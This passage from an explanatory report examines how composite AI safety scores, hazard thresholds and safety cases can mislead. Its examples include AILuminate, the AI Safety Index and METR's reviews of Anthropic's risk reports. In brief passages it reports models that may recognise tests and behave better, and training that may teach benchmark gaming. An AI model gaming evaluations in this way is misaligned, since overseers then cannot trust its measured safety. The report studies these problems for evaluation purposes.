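MLCommons describes no floor that would prevent this, but it also grades each hazard separately. The system in the example would get "Poor" for weapons because it has six times as many violations as the reference. A reader can apply a floor to those grades, for instance by rejecting any system graded below "Good" on weapons or child sexual exploitation.

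The grading scale does not penalize excessive caution. A chatbot that refused all 12,000 prompts would have no violations and earn "Excellent", so a buyer needs a separate test of whether the system is useful.

The adversarial component is also separate. The main benchmark simulates naive or moderately knowledgeable users and sends one prompt at a time. MLCommons has a draft Jailbreak Benchmark, which uses the same hazard categories and measures how much a system's safety deteriorates under attack. This design shows which harms the attacks lead to, which was left open for models A and B.

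### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies, and safety tests of their models are only part of the evidence. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain.

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators in a domain. Each reviewer decided which mattered most, so the weight of HELM Safety, for example, among the nine indicators of current harms is unknown. Each domain's grade is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain grades, which gives each domain a nominal weight of 17%. The index describes no minimum grade for individual domains.

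| Domain | Best grade | Companies with an F | Approximate influence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 | 19% |
| Current harms | B− | 2 | 15% |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 | 18% |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 | 11% |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 | 20% |
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 | 19% |

The shares are approximate because they come from the published letter grades, converted to numbers on the index's own scale, rather than from the reviewers' exact averages. Existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI, has the least influence because all nine companies did badly on it and their grades differ little. Information sharing has nearly twice as much influence because its grades run from B+ to D−.

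Existential safety is still important even though it has little influence on the ranking. If the index treated an F in any domain as an overall fail, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass. The existential safety grades would be enough to fail all the others, including Meta, which ranks fourth with a D+. The average is useful for comparing companies, but a minimum grade in each domain would show whether any of them does well enough.

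The evidence behind the index includes a real example like models A and B. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, averages six safety tests on a dashboard where lower scores are better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a better average (42.3) than xAI's Grok 4.3 (47.1). But on a set of hazardous virology questions that models should refuse, GPT-5.5 scores 84.0 and Grok 4.3 scores 43.9, which presumably means that GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many.

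GPT-5.5 has the better average because it resists attacks on AI agents better (41.5 against 90.1) and lies less under pressure (9.9 against 48.3). Someone worried mainly about biological weapons would reverse the ranking. But the test measures only what the model itself refuses, and a company may also block dangerous requests with separate filters.

### When a safety score measures capability

A safety score can also mislead by rising whenever models become more capable. Ren and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. They used the first principal component of many models' results on standard capability tests as a capability score, much as some general-ability indices do. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

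About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlations were around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. Other benchmarks had little or negative correlation with capability. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous because they knew more.

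Suppose the builder adds one such test to the invented models' composite, a fifth component on truthfulness, where the more capable A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.50. A's lead in the mean grows from 0.0325 to 0.086. A's developer then releases a more capable version that scores 0.90 on truthfulness and behaves exactly as before on the other four tests. Its composite rises by 0.020, more than the 0.018 it would have gained by cutting its severe failures from 10% to 1%.

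If truthfulness also has the widest spread, the whole safety ranking can become a capability ranking. For example, if a score averages four refusal tests on which all models score between 0.95 and 0.99 and a truthfulness test on which they range from 0.40 to 0.80, the refusal tests together can shift the mean by at most 0.032, while truthfulness can shift it by up to 0.080. If two models were more than 0.16 apart on truthfulness, the more truthful one would rank higher regardless of their refusal scores.

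A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may give patients fewer dangerous answers, which is a real gain in safety. The correlation also depends on which models are tested, and tends to be higher when they differ widely in ability. But when the correlation is high, developers would probably have improved the score anyway by making their models more capable, so a rise in the score is poor evidence of extra work on safety.

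Capability can enter a safety score unnoticed through a calibration test. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard includes calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that reports 90% confidence on every question and answers 20% correctly has an error of 70 points. If a later version answers 50% correctly and still reports 90% confidence on every question, the error falls to 40 points, although the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. This component has an influence share of about 22% in the dashboard's average, across the seven models with results on all six tests.

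The Future of Life Institute nevertheless says the dashboard's tests correlate weakly with general capabilities, citing Ren and colleagues. That study predates all the models in the 2026 table, so the claim needs rechecking on current models.

Scores on refusal tests seem to depend less on capability. In the AILuminate results, which cover models from 2024, the larger and smaller versions within each of the Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families got the same grade. The small Gemma 2 9B was graded "Very Good", above GPT-4o and the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral Large and the small Ministral 8B both got "Fair" without a filter and "Good" with an output filter, so adding a filter raised the grade but using the larger model did not. In HELM Safety's 2024 results, Llama 3 8B scored 0.727 on HarmBench, higher than Llama 3 70B at 0.640. The independent information that Shi and colleagues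 found in StrongReject, another refusal test, fits this pattern.

A builder can check whether a composite safety score partly reflects general capability by correlating each component with a capability index across the models compared. Highly correlated components can go into a separate score so that gains in general ability don't offset failures to refuse harmful requests.

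## Using a composite score in a safety case

A developer who cites a composite score as evidence of safety has to explain why a high score means the system is safe enough. A safety case sets out that explanation so that others can check it.

### How a safety case is built

The nuclear, aviation and rail industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds to the usual definition that the developer must be able to defend the argument, and that it applies only to a particular context of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, which specifies the system and setting covered.

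Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) wrote a template for one hazard, cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, build it from five elements:

- A claim is a statement about the world, for example that the AI system cannot make cyberattackers more effective.
- An argument breaks a claim into smaller claims, or replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to test.
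- Evidence supports the most specific claims. It can be a test result, an expert's opinion or an independent review.
- A side-claim states an assumption that an argument needs, for example that a list of risks is complete.
- A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The template starts with the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It then describes specific routes to harm, such as a technical non-expert using the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. For each route, the developer tests the system on tasks that require the same skills, such as hacking exercises. The evidence might be that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. Side-claims justify the inferences between these steps, for instance that the exercises are representative of real attacks.

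This is an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A developer can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system could cause it but will reliably behave well.

Cyber risk is only one branch of a full safety case. Goemans and colleagues propose a separate safety case for each risk domain, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI system. They add a side-claim that the list includes every major domain and that the risks are still acceptable when added together. A composite score averages results across branches, so it needs a different argument.

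### From a passing score to "safe enough"

Suppose a developer argues that the composite exceeds a threshold $T$, so the system is safe enough. The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

1. The components cover all the serious hazards.
2. Each component measures the hazard it is supposed to measure.
3. The weights trade one harm against another correctly.
4. No system with an unacceptable set of component scores can reach $T$.
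5. The result would be the same with other reasonable items, runs and scoring choices.

A composite score may include tests for many hazards while one component determines which systems pass. In the HELM Safety results of November 2025, the models differed widely only on HarmBench. A model that averages 0.97 on the other four tests needs only 0.62 on HarmBench to reach a composite score of 0.90, so a threshold of 0.90 would work much like a lenient pass mark on HarmBench alone.

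A component may also dominate a composite score because it measures something other than its intended hazard. BBQ had the largest influence on the HELM Safety scores of May 2026, and its most extreme result, a 0.00, was probably a formatting failure. Under the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer must defend the side-claim that a test represents the real hazard. In a composite, that defense matters most for the component with the most influence.

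The weights are correct only if they reflect how much harm each kind of failure causes, and normalization can undo well-chosen weights. Suppose experts give severe hazards four times the weight of toxic language. If the models' scores span 0.20 on severe hazards and 0.02 on toxicity, min–max scaling stretches the toxicity scores ten times as much as the severe-hazard scores. A raw difference in toxicity then changes the composite 2.5 times as much as an equal difference in severe hazards.

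A composite score used against a threshold $T$ needs the same checks as a ranking, to see whether the result holds up under noise and other reasonable scoring choices. A threshold also lets a developer keep testing until a version passes. Suppose $T$ is 0.90, a system's true composite is 0.89, and the standard error is 0.01. The system has about a 16% chance of passing, but if the developer tests five equally good versions, each on fresh items, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. When one noisy component supplies most of the standard error, whether a version passes depends largely on luck on that component. Requiring the lower end of the composite's confidence interval to exceed $T$ makes a lucky pass less likely.

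Averaging reduces errors only if they are independent. With ten equally weighted components, independent errors of 0.05 on each give the composite an error of about 0.016. If all ten scores are 0.05 too high for the same reason, the composite is also 0.05 too high.

Models that suspect they are being tested can cause this kind of shared error, because they may behave better on many components at once. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Training can have a similar effect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Influence shares cannot reveal a distortion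 that raises every model's scores equally, because adding the same amount to every score leaves variances and covariances unchanged.

### What a threshold guarantees

The premise that no unacceptable system can reach $T$ can be checked with algebra. Suppose that all scores run from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1, and a system's composite is at least $T$. The other components contribute the most when they are all perfect, and their contribution is then $1 - w_i$. Component $i$ must supply the rest:

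$$w_i x_i \ge T - (1 - w_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i \ge 1 - \frac{1 - T}{w_i}.$$

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the threshold guarantees nothing about that component. The table gives the lowest score that a passing system can have on a component:

| Weight of the component | $T = 0.90$ | $T = 0.95$ | $T = 0.99$ | $T = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
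| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

If the threshold for a composite score is 0.90, a system with perfect scores on the other components can pass while failing half the items on a component with a weight of 0.2, or every item on a component with a weight of 0.1. To guarantee a score of at least 0.99 on a component with a weight of 0.1, the composite threshold must be 0.999.

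A composite score threshold of 0.90 allows a weighted failure rate of 10%, and all of those failures can fall on one hazard. With $k$ equally weighted components and a threshold of $T$, the failure rate on any one component can be as high as $k(1-T)$. At a threshold of 0.95, that is 25% with five components and 100% with twenty. Adding components therefore improves coverage but weakens the guarantee that a fixed threshold provides for each hazard.

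HELM Safety averages five equally weighted components, so a model could score zero on any one of them and still meet a threshold of 0.80. GLM 5.1 would pass with its mean of 0.812, despite scoring 0.46 on XSTest. The top grade in MLCommons' AILuminate is strict enough to guarantee a measured failure rate below 1.2% in each of the twelve hazard categories.

Very strict thresholds can fail good systems for trivial reasons. Suppose that 2% of a toxicity test's answer key is wrong, and the test is one of ten equal components. A system that behaves perfectly on every component scores 0.98 on that test and 0.998 overall, so it misses a threshold of 0.999. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.997 to allow for such errors, but a system could then pass while failing 3% of the items on weapons.

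Increasing the weight of the severe component can raise the minimum score that component needs for the system to pass, but never above the threshold $T$, even at a weight of 1. No choice of weights can therefore make a threshold of 0.90 guarantee a score of 0.99 on any component.

A geometric mean gives a slightly better bound, $x_i \ge T^{1/w_i}$. At a threshold of 0.90 and a weight of 0.1, the guaranteed component score is 0.35 instead of 0. But guaranteeing 0.99 at that weight still takes a threshold of about 0.999.

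The bound also holds only if every component has a maximum score. Z-scores have no fixed maximum, so a high enough score on one component can offset any result on another. Under min–max scaling, the best model in the comparison scores 1, so a threshold guarantees only that a system is not too far behind that model. If the best model helps with 20% of weapons requests, a system that also helps with 20% scores 1 on that component.

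A floor avoids all these calculations because it sets the minimum for each hazard directly.

### When the composite rises and a hazard gets worse

A composite can also mislead a developer who compares successive versions of one system. Suppose that ten tests have equal weights, the threshold is 0.90, and a new version changes on only two of the tests:

| Test | Old version | New version | Effect on the composite |
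|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing biological weapons requests | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.009 |
| Resisting attacks on AI agents | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.020 |
| Other eight tests, on average | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Composite | 0.903 | 0.914 | +0.011 |

Both versions pass and the new one scores higher, although it fails ten times as many biological weapons requests.

Gains in the composite score tend to come from the test with the most room for improvement. The old version could gain up to 0.040 in the composite by resisting attacks better, but at most 0.001 by refusing more biological weapons requests. A developer who picks training methods by their effect on the composite will therefore tend to favour methods that help against attacks on agents, even if those methods slightly weaken refusals elsewhere.

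Comparing versions one component at a time reveals declines that the composite hides, if the tests are large enough. With 100 items per version, a rise in failures from 1% to 10% is nearly three standard errors. A rise from 1% to 2% still doubles the number of failures, but the difference reaches two standard errors only with about 1,200 items per version. A developer can set a rule in advance that no severe hazard may get worse by more than a stated margin, whatever happens to the composite.

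### Arguments that need every claim to hold

The alternative is to argue separately that each hazard is acceptable, and to conclude that the system is safe enough only if all of those claims hold. A strong result on one hazard then can't make up for a weak result on another.

The cost is that doubts accumulate. If $p_i$ is the confidence in sub-claim $i$, expressed as a probability, the confidence that all of them hold lies between two limits:

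$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all hold}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

Confidence that all the sub-claims hold can't exceed confidence in the weakest one. Its lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the doubts about each sub-claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for building safety arguments, recommends this sum as a sound but often highly conservative way to calculate overall doubt. If the sub-claims are independent, the joint confidence is the product of the confidence in each.

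Suppose that a developer's case has five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from weapons is acceptable | 99% | 1% |
| The risk from cyberattacks is acceptable | 95% | 5% |
| The risk of losing control is acceptable | 90% | 10% |
| The list leaves out no major hazard | 95% | 5% |
| The risks are acceptable when added together | 97% | 3% |

The doubts add up to 24%, so the joint confidence is at least 76%. It can't exceed 90%, and it is 78% if the sub-claims are independent. Averaging the five figures would give 95%, which repeats the mistake of the composite score by letting strong claims make up for weak ones.

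The table also shows that halving the doubt about loss of control would remove five percentage points of doubt, while eliminating all doubt about weapons would remove only one. *Assurance 2.0* similarly advises developers to aim for about the same high level of confidence in every claim.

High overall confidence is hard to reach when every part of a safety case must hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small section of a cyber misuse case, with seven parts that all had to hold. Multiplying 95% confidence in each part would give only 70% overall. To reach 95% overall, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, whether they added doubts or multiplied probabilities. They expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about the future.

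This difficulty is not a reason to prefer the composite, because the inference from a passing score to safety also depends on all five of its premises being true. If a developer is 95% confident in each premise, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. A developer can be almost certain that a system scored above 0.90 on a particular set of tests, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the system is safe enough.

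Barrett and colleagues note that the figures might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. Anthropic argues in this way that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means acting on aims the developer did not intend. The supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the details of the actual training, and alignment tests. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

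Several arguments about the same hazard can make up for one another's weaknesses, since any one of them may be enough. This works only if they would fail for different reasons. If a model can tell when it is being tested, for example, four arguments based on tests may all fail together. A strong argument about one hazard cannot make up for a weak argument about another, because a good defense against cyberattacks does nothing to prevent a biological attack.

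An average can be misleading even for a single hazard when either of two protections would be enough to prevent the harm. Suppose one model scores 1 on inability to design a dangerous virus and 0 on refusing to try. Its average is 0.5, although it can't design the virus. Another model that scores 0.5 on both has the same average but is more dangerous, because it can help with some of the work and often agrees to.

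### Developers' thresholds in 2025 and 2026

The main published frameworks from AI developers set thresholds by hazard instead of by composite score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

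OpenAI applied the higher threshold, Critical, in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model to reach it, for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. That finding was enough to require stronger safeguards, even if the model's capability in other areas was low. The governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet new legal requirements also lists risks by area, including cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

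Anthropic has separate thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and its August 2026 report rates each threat separately. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", while automated research stayed at "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. An average rating would have hidden which threats had changed, and a composite of model test scores might not have reflected the classifier gap at all.

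Separate thresholds make the consequences of crossing one clearer, but people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August report had rated this risk with less confidence than before, partly because models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests.

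METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate. A safety case can show whether those conditions apply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because unexpected new behaviour at each level of capability makes them harder to write rigorously than in aviation or nuclear power.

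OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for research, staff use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it can move to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

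The most important evidence changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on investigating misuse. A composite that used the same weights at every stage would be a poor fit, even if its tests were excellent.

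### What METR's agreement rested on

Anthropic's first published argument of this kind was a practice run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed that report and, in March 2026, a later one on Claude Opus 4.6.

In the March review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the sub-claims weak unless supported by further analysis, and noted minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A composite of test scores would not include that evidence.

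The August 2026 report covered stronger models and organized its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

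METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So one part of the argument supported most of the conclusion, much as one component can determine most of a composite score. Limited capability also stops applying as a reason as models improve. If a later model can cause the harm, the developer will need better evidence about alignment and safeguards, even if every test score stays the same. Readers of the review can see this because METR assessed the reasons separately, but they could not have seen it from a composite score of 0.93 for both models.

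The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

### Where composites are useful

A composite works well for screening, because a low score is more conclusive than a high one. Suppose that each component $i$ has a floor $F_i$. Any system that meets every floor has a composite of at least

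$$\sum_i w_i F_i,$$

so a system below that value must miss at least one floor. With ten equally weighted tests, a floor of 0.98 on severe hazards and floors of 0.80 on the other nine, the cutoff is 0.818. A buyer can reject any system below it without seeing the component scores. A system above it may still miss a floor, so it needs a closer look.

Screening can also use smaller samples. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each item, its score on one 50-item test has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points, while the average of ten such tests has a standard error of 1.3. A quick round of testing can therefore identify systems that are weak overall, although it can't establish that any one hazard is under control.

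The same reduction in noise makes composites useful for tracking trends. If a change in training improves every component by one point, the improvement may be too small to detect on any single test but clear in the average. The comparison is fair only if the tests, scales and weights stay fixed. Even then, the composite needs to be accompanied by a list of any components that got worse.

The best argument for a composite in a safety case is that harms from different sources add up. Ten hazards can each pose an acceptable risk and still be unacceptable together, which is why the template from Goemans and colleagues includes a side-claim about the total. Checking every floor does not answer that question. An estimate of expected harm does:

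$$H = \sum_i n_i\,h_i\,f_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times a hazard is likely to arise, $h_i$ is the average harm from a failure and $f_i$ is the failure rate. This is a weighted sum with a reason for its weights. Compensation is appropriate here to the extent that the harms really are comparable, because preventing a larger harm does outweigh causing a smaller one.

A composite score can be badly wrong if one of its inputs is wrong. Suppose a system receives a million mildly harmful requests a month and fails on 5% of them, and each failure does one unit of harm. It also receives 100 requests for help with a severe attack and fails on 1% of them, and each failure does a million units of harm. The expected harm is 50,000 units from the mild requests and 1,000,000 from the severe ones, so the severe hazard accounts for 95% of the total. If the estimate of harm per severe attack is ten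 times too high, the true total is only a seventh as large.

Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative standard of acceptable risk because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and that linking test results to one would suggest more rigour than the methods have. Expected harm treats a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to many minor harms with the same expected total. A developer who finds that unacceptable can keep a minimum safety score for the severe hazard and use expected harm only to compare the systems that meet it.

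Each use requires different disclosures:

| Use of the composite | What its publisher should disclose |
|---|---|
| Screening | The weights, the floor for each hazard, and what further testing follows a pass |
| Tracking a trend | The change in every component, the largest decline, and any change in tests, scales or weights |
| Estimating expected harm | The assumed frequency and severity of each hazard, with a range for both, and each hazard's share of the total |
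| Supporting a safety case | Every component score with its error, the lowest score each hazard could have at the threshold, why each test represents its hazard, and any signs that the system recognized the tests |

Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. For a composite score, that would include the responses to individual items where publication is safe, so that outside researchers could check the scoring and apply their own floors and weights.
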